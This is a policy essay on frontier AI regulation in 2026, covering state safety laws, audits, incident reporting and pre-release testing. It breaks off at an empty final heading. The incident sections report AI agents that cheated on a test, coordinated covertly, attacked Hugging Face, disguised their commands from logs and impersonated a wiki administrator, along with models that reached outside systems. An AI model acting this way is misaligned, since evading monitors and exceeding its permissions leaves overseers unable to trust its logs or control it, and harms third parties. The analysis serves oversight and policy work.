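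Officials may know that an applicant is a front for a foreign intelligence service when a company does not. They may also favour contractors or political allies, and the order does little to prevent this. It contains no criteria for choosing partners, according to A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*, and it gives a rejected firm no right to go to court. The order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence, but in the same month the administration forced Anthropic to take Fable 5 and Mythos offline for some weeks, according to The Record. A developer might therefore hesitate to refuse officials' suggestions.

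### Whether repairs keep pace

The order also created a clearinghouse, a central office for reports of software flaws. Its job is to prevent duplicate scanning, confirm that reported flaws are real, and coordinate which flaws to fix first and how to get the fixes to users. The White House launched it in July under the name Gold Eagle. The Treasury, CISA and the Department of War manage it, according to the law firm Wiley's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. It was already receiving reports when it launched, according to Inside Privacy's *White House launches Gold Eagle AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*.

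Gold Eagle coordinates repairs but does not order companies to make them, as SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) notes. At launch, the administration had not explained how it would protect the data, a serious omission because the data could become a list of unrepaired flaws in essential services. Companies also have a reason not to take part, since a bank that reports its flaws could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits, according to a lawyer cited in Pape's *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (2026).

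Fixing flaws was already the slow step. *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) cites a figure from the security firm Mandiant that patches arrive on average seven days after exploits. In such cases users have nothing to install when the attacks begin, which is a good argument for letting defenders search first. But unpatched flaws are accumulating. VibeCodeHQ relays Anthropic's statement in April that more than 99% of the flaws Mythos had found were still unpatched, which is not surprising so soon after discovery. Slashpage's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch* describes a later warning that the backlog was still growing after the count of discovered flaws had passed 10,000. Both accounts are second-hand, and figures for completed repairs are much scarcer than those for discoveries.

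When maintainers repair flaws more slowly than models find them, better discovery adds little protection unless it also helps maintainers decide what to repair first. Suppose a model finds 1,000 serious flaws, maintainers can repair 100 a month, and attackers get a comparable model after six months. By then, 400 flaws would still be open, and attackers could use their model to find them. If the first model had found 2,000 flaws, 1,400 would still be open. If maintainers could instead repair 200 a month, they would finish the original 1,000 in five months, before attackers get their model.

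Gold Eagle could help with that choice, and the experts Geller interviewed agreed, although they considered the government's promises overblown. But it does not supply people to make the repairs. Luta Security, a consultancy, compares a disclosure programme without that capacity to "an organism without a digestive system". HackerOne, a bug-reporting company, likewise warns in a CyberScoop commentary that the clearinghouse could collect information and then stall at fixing the flaws.

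Open-source projects have the least capacity to repair flaws, since volunteers maintain many of them. Anthropic has given $4 million to open-source security organisations and promised another $35 million in credits for its models. The credits can pay for a model to draft repairs, but a maintainer still has to read each one and check whether it breaks something else.

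## Safety frameworks, independent audits and incident reports

The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois require a large developer to write, publish and follow its own plan for managing catastrophic risk, but they set no level of safety that a model must reach. To check whether a developer has complied, officials must rely on its reports, on employees who speak up and, in Illinois from 2028, on an outside auditor.

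### From the plan to the incident report

California's *SB 53* was the first of these laws to take effect, on January 1, 2026. It requires a large frontier developer's safety framework to explain how the company decides that a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does about the risk, how it protects the weights from theft and how it uses outside assessors. The framework must also cover risks from models that only the company's own staff use, including the risk that such a model gets around human oversight. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days.

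The company publishes a transparency report with each new frontier model. The report gives basic facts, such as the model's intended uses, and summarises the company's assessment of catastrophic risk and outside evaluators' role in it. The company may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but it must describe the kind of information removed and keep the full version for five years. It also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

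A company must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Four kinds of event count:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or theft or alteration of them, that leads to death or injury
- actual harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury
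- a model's use of deception to defeat its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

A false or misleading statement about following the framework also breaks the law, so the attorney general can sue a company over its own promises. That gives the company a reason to promise little. It could easily fall short of a commitment to 200 hours of expert testing, but would almost never fall short of a commitment to "appropriate" testing. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a complaint of this kind from Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, who objected that Anthropic was the first company to add a weaker "frontier compliance framework" to its existing voluntary policy, and that the new document contains nothing binding on internal use. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended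 the change as necessary for flexibility. Companies do need some flexibility because tests become outdated within months, but a law that enforces only their own promises doesn't cover anything they leave out.

### The three state laws compared

New York's RAISE Act became similar to California's law only after Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the original was too broad and unspecific. She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). DLA Piper (2026) describes the three states' laws as very similar in scope and substance, except for the audit in Illinois's SB 315. The table covers the duties of the largest developers.

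| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives them | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency agency and the attorney general |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
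| Whistleblower section | Yes | None of its own | Yes |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, but framework and audit from January 1, 2028 |

Illinois shortens its reporting deadline to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the law's duties take effect in stages, with the whistleblower rules and a disclosure to the state among those that begin in 2027.

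The penalties are small for the companies with the heaviest duties. Those duties begin at $500 million in revenue, and a $1 million fine is 0.2% of that. The leading developers earn many times more. New York's original bill allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Companies may still fear the publicity of a lawsuit more than the fine.

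New York also gave its Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, broad power to write rules. The department could use that power to demand more detail than the act does, which might matter more than the shorter deadline for reporting incidents.

### Europe's code of practice

Independent experts drafted the EU's Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter spells out the AI Act's duties for developers of models with systemic risk. A signatory writes a safety framework, as in California, but it must also define in advance what level of risk it will accept and hold back any model that exceeds that level. It sends the framework and a detailed report on each model to the Commission's AI Office, but much of this material is not public.

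Under the code, a signatory has two days to file a first incident report after learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The deadline is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The final report is due within 60 days of the end of the incident.

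Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code in 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, Meta refused to sign, and the Commission's first list of signatories included no Chinese developer. A company that does not sign must still comply with the Act and show its compliance in some other way.

### What an auditor can be asked

An auditor might check whether a company followed its plan, whether the plan is adequate, or whether the model is safe. A company might promise in its framework to spend 100 hours testing whether a model helps with biological weapons before employees start using it. An auditor can check compliance by comparing the test logs with the date employees got access. To judge adequacy, the auditor has to decide whether 100 hours is enough, whether the testers know how a laboratory works, and whether a bad result would stop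 the company from going ahead. To judge safety, the auditor has to examine the model and the safeguards around it. Compliance alone doesn't show whether a model is safe, because a company can follow a poor plan and release a dangerous model, or ignore its plan and release a harmless one.

Illinois requires only the compliance check. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says developers must hire an independent third party to audit their compliance. The choice is understandable because, of the three, only compliance has a written standard, though the company wrote it. Such an audit is weak because a company with a vague plan can easily pass it.

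Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the evaluation nonprofit METR, doubts that even the companies' present claims are precise enough to check. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), which gives her personal views, she argues that no settled method exists for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. A model may also have learned to do well on the alignment tests that companies report without being any safer. She would rather have outsiders investigate and publish evidence, as scientists do, than certify claims. If she is right, a law requiring safety audits today would mostly produce auditors' opinions.

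### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's work on Anthropic shows how widely the answers can differ. Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, considers three ways its models could contribute to a catastrophe: misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend), the automation of AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. On misalignment, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent most of the harm if it did occur.

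*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is METR's October assessment of that section's argument. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it but did neither, and METR did not change any of its conclusions while Anthropic reviewed the draft.

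Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July 2026. They agreed mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and much less because of alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

These conclusions are consistent, as a simplified calculation shows. Treat the risk as the product of three probabilities: that a model is able to cause a catastrophe, that it is misaligned in a way that would lead to one, and that the safeguards fail. With made-up figures of 1%, 10% and 50%, the risk is

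0.01 × 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.05%

A reviewer who finds the evidence on alignment and safeguards worthless can set the last two figures to 100%, and the risk is still only 1%. If a later model has a 50% chance of being able to cause a catastrophe, the company's estimate rises to 2.5%, but the reviewer's rises to 50%. Poor evidence about models' alignment makes little difference to the total until the models are strong, and by then the company needs to have gathered better evidence.

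Jurkovic and colleagues also read examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This gap is a serious problem for laws that rely on published reports but allow companies to redact them.

METR got much more access for its next assessment, which covered the automation of AI research. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed in November that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An auditor checking whether a company followed its plan would face the same difficulty, because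 the answer can depend on whether a model crossed a threshold that experts place differently.

The reviewers had greater access than in October but could publish less of what they saw. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers advance faster. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but readers had to take more of the reasoning on trust than in October, when Anthropic had removed nothing. A regulator with a duty of confidentiality could read the removed evidence.

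Outside review can improve a company's work even when it has no legal force. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic then planned to revise the report, and METR published an updated review alongside the original so that readers could see what had changed.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an AI agent has to exploit a known software flaw and retrieve a piece of hidden data as proof. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents given these tasks looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they found they could exchange messages through a shared system for installing software.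 About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files. On July 11 some agents began attacking the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and about 700 eventually took part. METR concluded that they were mainly looking for information about how the test's automatic scoring worked.

The public learned of the attack ten days later. OpenAI announced it on July 21, and Hugging Face published a technical timeline on July 27, according to the notes to *The perilous state of frontier AI*. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, then spent six days at OpenAI's offices and published their findings on August 26. They read about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, relying heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. In about 7% of the records they evaluated, an agent had disguised some of the commands it ran, so the company's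 logs were not fully reliable evidence.

OpenAI set the limits of the investigation, which excluded a later break-in to OpenAI's own computers and the company's plans to prevent a repeat. The published report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did that week, but not of whether OpenAI has fixed the cause. METR has since described what a full investigation should cover, including whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the planned remedies would work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and that METR suggests narrower investigations first to establish the basic facts.

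### Which laws required a report

Californian officials said the attack did not meet the threshold for a mandatory report, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. This is a defensible reading of SB 53, because the attack caused no known death or injury and nobody stole OpenAI's weights. The clause on deception comes closest to applying, since agents tried to mislead the test's scoring system and OpenAI had not designed the test to provoke that. But the deception must also show a materially higher catastrophic risk, and the developer is the first to judge whether it does.

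New York's and Illinois's laws were not yet in force, and their 72-hour deadline would have made no difference if the same threshold had excused OpenAI from reporting. The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 was broader because it also covered cases where a frontier model acted on its own rather than at a user's request, if this was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The amended act uses California's term instead.

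The EU's rules fit the case better. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, and the code gave it five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model covered by the code. One of the models in the test was an internal one that OpenAI had not released, which in another case could make it harder to tell whether the code applies. GovAI points out that the EU does not require an independent investigation afterwards. The regulator therefore depends on the developer's account unless it uses its powers to demand information.

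California's reporting threshold is too high to learn from near misses. Reporting an event to officials takes a company little work compared with testing a model, and events that hurt nobody can reveal the same faults as a disaster. A better rule would require a confidential report whenever a model gains unauthorised access to someone else's computers, without asking the company to predict how much worse the event might have been.

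### Incidents that companies find late or never report

A reporting deadline starts only when someone notices the incident. After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own cybersecurity tests and on July 30 disclosed three cases in which its models had gained access to outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search missed some records. In August, staff preparing material for METR found these records, which contained a fourth case, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no others of similar severity. The company deserves credit for publishing this, but the fourth case went unnoticed for about seven months and was found partly because outsiders had asked for the data. Requiring developers to search their test records regularly would help more here than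 shortening the deadline.

In other cases, a company may know about an incident and not disclose it. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) describes how OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it to exchange messages, sometimes under a name that closely imitated an administrator's. OpenAI seems to have known about this for many months before it became public.

The laws also don't cover incidents that involve no frontier developer. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites an experiment at the University of Toronto in which publicly available models, running on local machines, powered a computer worm that adapted as it spread. If a criminal did the same, the model's developer might never hear of it. According to IRMI, New York will also let members of the public report incidents. This could help if the state has enough staff to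 sort good reports from bad ones.

The US government took up incident reporting in October, after Anthropic disclosed that a model in testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but the form had failed to load. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that a White House task force responded by saying developers must disclose incidents immediately, and put a defence official in charge of designing the process. Three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents the same month. At the end of November, *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) still described companies as deciding how, when and what to report.

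### Employees who speak up

Employees may know about incidents that their company has not reported or that outside reviewers never saw. SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act. These employees can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power to investigate. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it and brief their directors every quarter.

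The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A programmer on another team who finds a falsified test record would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct but not reports of dangers that involve no violation. The high threshold for incidents also weakens the protection. An employee who had told the state about the takeover of the wiki might have struggled to show either a substantial catastrophic danger or a violation, since the company may have had no duty to report the takeover.

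New York relies on its general labour law to protect whistleblowers. In the EU, the Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects contractors and job applicants as well as employees, which suits an industry where outside firms do much of the testing.

### Transparency first, or audits now

John Bailey makes the case for starting with transparency in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes this approach as a way to build evidence for later regulation without freezing a technology that many people expect to be valuable. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by academics whom Governor Newsom asked for advice after vetoing SB 1047, helped prepare the way for SB 53. The argument for starting with transparency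 is strongest where a law would otherwise have to define what counts as adequate or safe. If experts can't yet agree on how to test for misalignment, a legislature that writes a test into law will probably choose a bad one. Published frameworks let researchers compare what companies do and find out what works.

Critics reply that such laws let companies assess themselves. METR's October review supports this criticism because it found that the public version of Anthropic's report made the company's monitoring look better than it was. Another item on Calvin's list also supports it. Anthropic wrote to Congress that incidents involving its models were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, and later retreated from that statement. Advocates of audits had tried and failed to get them into the Californian and New York laws, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as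 Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

The two approaches conflict less than they appear to in the debate. Auditors can check compliance without a settled science of AI safety, and without such audits, nobody outside a company can tell whether its staff follow its published framework. The practical obstacle is a shortage of qualified auditors. Auditing firms will need people who can read training records and test logs, and developers are competing to hire the same people. Illinois's 2028 start date gives auditors about a year and a half from the law's passage to prepare.

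### Who pays the auditor

A developer in Illinois will choose and pay its own auditor, as companies do for their financial accounts. An auditor who finds too many faults may lose the client, which is an incentive to report fewer. The federal FRONTIER Act would require verifiers to hold licences, which can keep out incompetent firms but do not remove this incentive.

METR avoids part of the problem by taking no payment from the companies it assesses, although it used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models in the Hugging Face investigation. But it still needs the companies' cooperation. Its investigators acknowledged that worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future had affected some of their decisions in drafting and editing the report, though they stood by their findings. This unusually candid admission suggests that unpaid reviewers can come under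 pressure too.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to step aside, that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can withdraw its access at will. The last point is the most important. A bank can't tell the government supervisors who work inside it to leave, which weakens Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to those supervisors. Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no shares in the company and should not depend on it financially, which is sensible but doesn't prevent Anthropic from withdrawing access.

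There is good evidence from another industry that how auditors are paid affects what they report. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories hired their own auditors to measure pollution, and the auditors routinely reported illegal emissions as legal. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues ran a randomised experiment there in which some factories' auditors were assigned at random, were paid a fixed fee from a central fund and faced spot checks of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a violation as compliance, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

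Illinois could adopt most of this design. Its emergency agency could assign the auditors and pay them from a fund to which every large developer contributes, and the law could guarantee them access that a company can't revoke. The spot checks would be harder to copy. An inspector can check a smoke reading by measuring the chimney again, but two competent auditors may disagree in good faith about whether a company followed a vague framework.

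## Testing before release and the power to stop a model

Officials can learn a great deal from incident reports and audits, but neither keeps a dangerous model off the market. American proposals to do that vary widely in strength. With a voluntary preview, a developer can choose to let the government test a model before release, whereas mandatory testing requires it. Emergency orders let officials halt a model they find dangerous, but the model stays on the market unless they act. Licensing keeps a covered model off the market until officials approve it.

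### The voluntary preview

President Trump set up a voluntary government preview of AI models in Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. A developer can ask the government whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model", which depends on a classified benchmark of cyber ability. If it does, officials can have access to the model for up to 30 days before the developer's other partners. If the developer then spends a month with those partners, the public would get the model about two months after the government does. The order, as published by the Federal Register, has no provision for a bad result, so officials can warn the developer but the order doesn't let them block the release.

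An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that some industry officials had wanted only 14. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* reports that the White House postponed a signing ceremony on May 21 over concerns about American competitiveness. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft had already submitted models to a Commerce Department centre for testing by agreement, and the order added a common threshold.

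A White House official confirmed on August 3 that the detailed framework was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The benchmarks and thresholds are classified. The White House also kept the framework itself private, although it is not classified, according to Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. On August 4, officials discussed the framework with more than ten companies and told them that the tests would not cover open-weight models for now, according to 高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

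The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns* (2026), and on October 13, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (2026). Conner notes that outsiders could not tell which models it covers, who may read it, or whether it stops a developer from sharing a model with foreign governments. Such a restriction would matter because the UK's AI Security Institute is among the most experienced testers of American models.

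Keeping the test questions secret is much easier to defend than keeping the procedure secret, such as who runs the test and how a company can dispute the result. The exemption for open-weight models is also hard to defend on safety grounds, because testing before release matters most for a model that nobody can withdraw afterward. A benchmark of cyber ability will not identify a model whose main danger is helping people make pathogens.

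### Mandatory testing

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, want government testing of advanced AI systems to be mandatory. Their bill, S. 2938, would create a programme in the Department of Energy to assess and monitor these systems. A developer that did not take part could not release its model, but a poor result would not trigger the ban. In September the senators pressed congressional leaders for a vote, writing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough", according to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

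The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would leave most of the assessment to private firms. The largest developers would have to hire an "independent verification organization" licensed by the Commerce Department. To get a licence, a firm would have to submit its proposed tests and methods and show that it is independent of the AI industry. Developers would have to give the verifier access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and the verifier would have to include models that the developer uses only internally.

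The verifier reports to the developer and the government at the same time, at least every six months. The developer then has 14 days to describe how it will fix any faults, and the verifier has another seven to judge whether those fixes are adequate. If new information overturns an earlier favourable finding, the verifier must file a supplementary report within seven days.

The verifiers would inspect the company continuously, but their timetable is not tied to releases. A developer could launch a new model two weeks after a favourable report without waiting for another. The Commerce Department could order an extra assessment, but the bill does not require one before launch.

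They would judge whether the company's safeguards are good enough that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. Suppose a model promises $50 billion in benefits and might cause a disaster costing $1 trillion, the equivalent of 100,000 deaths. If the chance of the disaster is 4%, the expected harm is

0.04 × $1 trillion = $40 billion

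and the model passes. It fails only if the chance exceeds 5%. Few people would knowingly accept a 4% chance of 100,000 deaths in return for faster programming and better customer service. A developer could also justify more risk by forecasting larger benefits, and a verifier chosen for its technical skill may be poorly placed to check an economic forecast. The bill does not tell verifiers to count only the benefits beyond those of existing models, although that is the gain the public would lose if the new one never appeared.

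A model can fail this standard and stay on sale. The bill's penalties for developers, up to $1 million per violation per day, are for violations such as withheld access, missing reports and false statements. The bill would require the Commerce Department to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, and the strength of the scheme depends heavily on those rules.

Verifiers would have a reason to be strict, because they could lose their licences for passing a model that turned out not to meet the requirements. But they would be immune from most lawsuits over a catastrophe, even if they had been careless. In a statement collected by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date, though Purser still wanted changes to the text.

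### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

If a verifier decides that a model falls short in a way that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can also act without a referral. An order can suspend a model entirely, limit it to certain users or uses, or require certain safeguards, such as allowing sales only with a biology filter switched on. An order can also stop training and internal use.

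The Secretary can serve a provisional order after only a preliminary determination, and the order takes effect at once. The company normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, unless the Secretary decides in writing that there is no time.

| Latest date | Step |
|---|---|
| March 11 | The company applies for a hearing |
| April 10 | The Secretary decides the case after the hearing |
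| April 15 | The provisional order expires after 45 days, unless a final order replaces it |
| July 14 | A final order issued on April 15 expires after 90 days |

To issue a final order, the Secretary must make a written finding that gives the facts and reasons. If the department has published relevant test methods, it must apply them first. The Secretary can renew a final order for up to 90 days at a time, with a new finding each time, and must lift any order once the danger has passed.

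At the hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order, a phrase the bill does not define. An officer chosen by the Secretary may run the hearing, so the department would judge its own case. Apart from constitutional claims, no court can review a provisional order until a final one replaces it. A company could therefore lose a model for 45 days without a judge looking at the evidence. The federal district court in Washington, D.C. can overturn a final order, but only if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful, which is hard for a company to prove when experts disagree.

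The word "imminent" should be the main safeguard against misuse, but the bill defines it loosely. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material chance of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Read literally, the definition could cover a model that poses such a risk today, even if any disaster is years away. A court might give "imminent" its ordinary meaning, but Congress could settle the point by requiring that the harm itself be likely soon.

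A company that violates an order faces a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about $55 million a day, so the prison term of up to ten years for wilful violations would probably deter its executives more. Orders also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. But an order would not cover someone who has already downloaded open weights and is not working with the developer.

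LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House referred the bill to committee on July 23, the day it was introduced. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that a month later Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a co-sponsor, was seeking a committee vote in September and, prompted by the Hugging Face attack, new language on containing models during tests. But in mid-September Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act on AI before its recess, which lasted until after the November elections.

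A different House bill, also from July 23, would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of systems it considers capable of causing "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. The department could also restrict models under the bill, Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*. Capability is a much easier test to meet than imminent risk, because a model may have the capability to help with an attack even when its safeguards reliably prevent it from doing so.

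### Licences in law and in practice

The section on frontier models in Executive Order 14409 expressly does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Officials keep their powers under other laws, and later that month the Commerce Department used one of them.

Mills (2026) reports in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* that the department sent Anthropic a letter requiring export licences for its Mythos and Fable models after researchers had found ways around their safeguards. Mills describes this as the first use of export controls directly on model weights. The administration used the letter to force the models offline in June. According to 高, at the end of that month OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a few trusted partners at the government's request, and officials approved access case by case.

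Conner therefore calls the result a de facto licensing system. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, similarly told Yicai that companies cannot realistically refuse once the White House sees a risk to national security. The two cases from June support this view, though neither shows that officials would block a model whose developer had completed the preview.

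An informal licence is in some ways worse than a formal one, because a licensing statute would normally set a standard, a deadline and a way to appeal. As far as outsiders could see, developers had none of these in June. Before the August meeting, five Democratic senators complained that companies needed clear public rules instead of shifting instructions, and asked the White House to explain its grounds for restricting Anthropic's exports.

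China has a more formal system, in which most public chatbots must pass a security assessment and register before launch. Under the FRONTIER Act's weaker counterpart, large developers would have to file an ownership statement and pay a fee before developing or operating a frontier model, but the Commerce Department could not reject the filing over objections to the model.

### Rival proposals from Congress and industry

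Senate negotiators began drafting another bill in September. John Thune, the majority leader, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar led the talks. Reuters reported, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, that the bill would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and would let the government block the release of models it judges unsafe. A company could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators disagreed about who should run the tests, and Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts.

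Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill on September 24 to create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. The board would evaluate risks and set binding standards, with fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026). In October the Senate Commerce Committee's top Democrat published a separate framework for catastrophic risks, as Law360 reported in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

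The companies disagree too. In August, according to Yicai, Google favoured an industry-backed body, under federal oversight, to verify voluntary audits. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia opposed early limits on the models themselves. Anthropic wanted mandatory tests and government power to block dangerous models, but the bill it circulated in Congress was more limited. Politico published the confidential draft on October 16. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that the draft would not require evaluators to have a licence, and would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

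Anthropic's leaked draft bill and the FRONTIER Act describe the danger in similar words but differ on whether a model must stop before the case goes to court. Under the FRONTIER Act, the model stops and the company goes to court afterward. Under Anthropic's draft, the model keeps running while the government goes to court. Even a fast court case may take too long if a model is already helping people build weapons, but it protects the company and its customers if officials are mistaken or acting on a grudge. A reasonable compromise would let an order take effect at once but require a judge to review it within a few days, as courts do with other emergency orders.

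Dario Amodei's November plan for legislation, described in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. It would also make a developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The wait addresses a gap in rules about release, since a company can use a model in its own research without releasing it. Amodei opposes a general pause.

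| Proposal | Who tests | Power over a model | What officials must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Federal agencies, if the developer agrees | None | Not applicable |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Department of Energy | No release for developers that don't take part | That the developer did not take part |
| Schatz-Warner bill | A new AI Safety Board | Daily fines | A breach of the board's standards |
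| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private verifiers | The Commerce Secretary can suspend or restrict it | Imminent catastrophic risk, at first only on a preliminary view |
| Senate draft | In dispute | The government can block release, subject to court challenge | That the model is unsafe, with details unsettled |
| Anthropic's leaked bill | Evaluators without a licence | The government can block it through a court | Imminent catastrophic risk |
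| Amodei's November plan | Outside testers and evaluators inside companies | The government can block training | That the training is risky |

The FRONTIER Act would also restrain the government by making the act's emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A company could sue if an official used any other method. This would discourage a repeat of what happened in June, but the Commerce Department could still require an export licence if it gave a different reason, such as the risk of a foreign army obtaining the weights.

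### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

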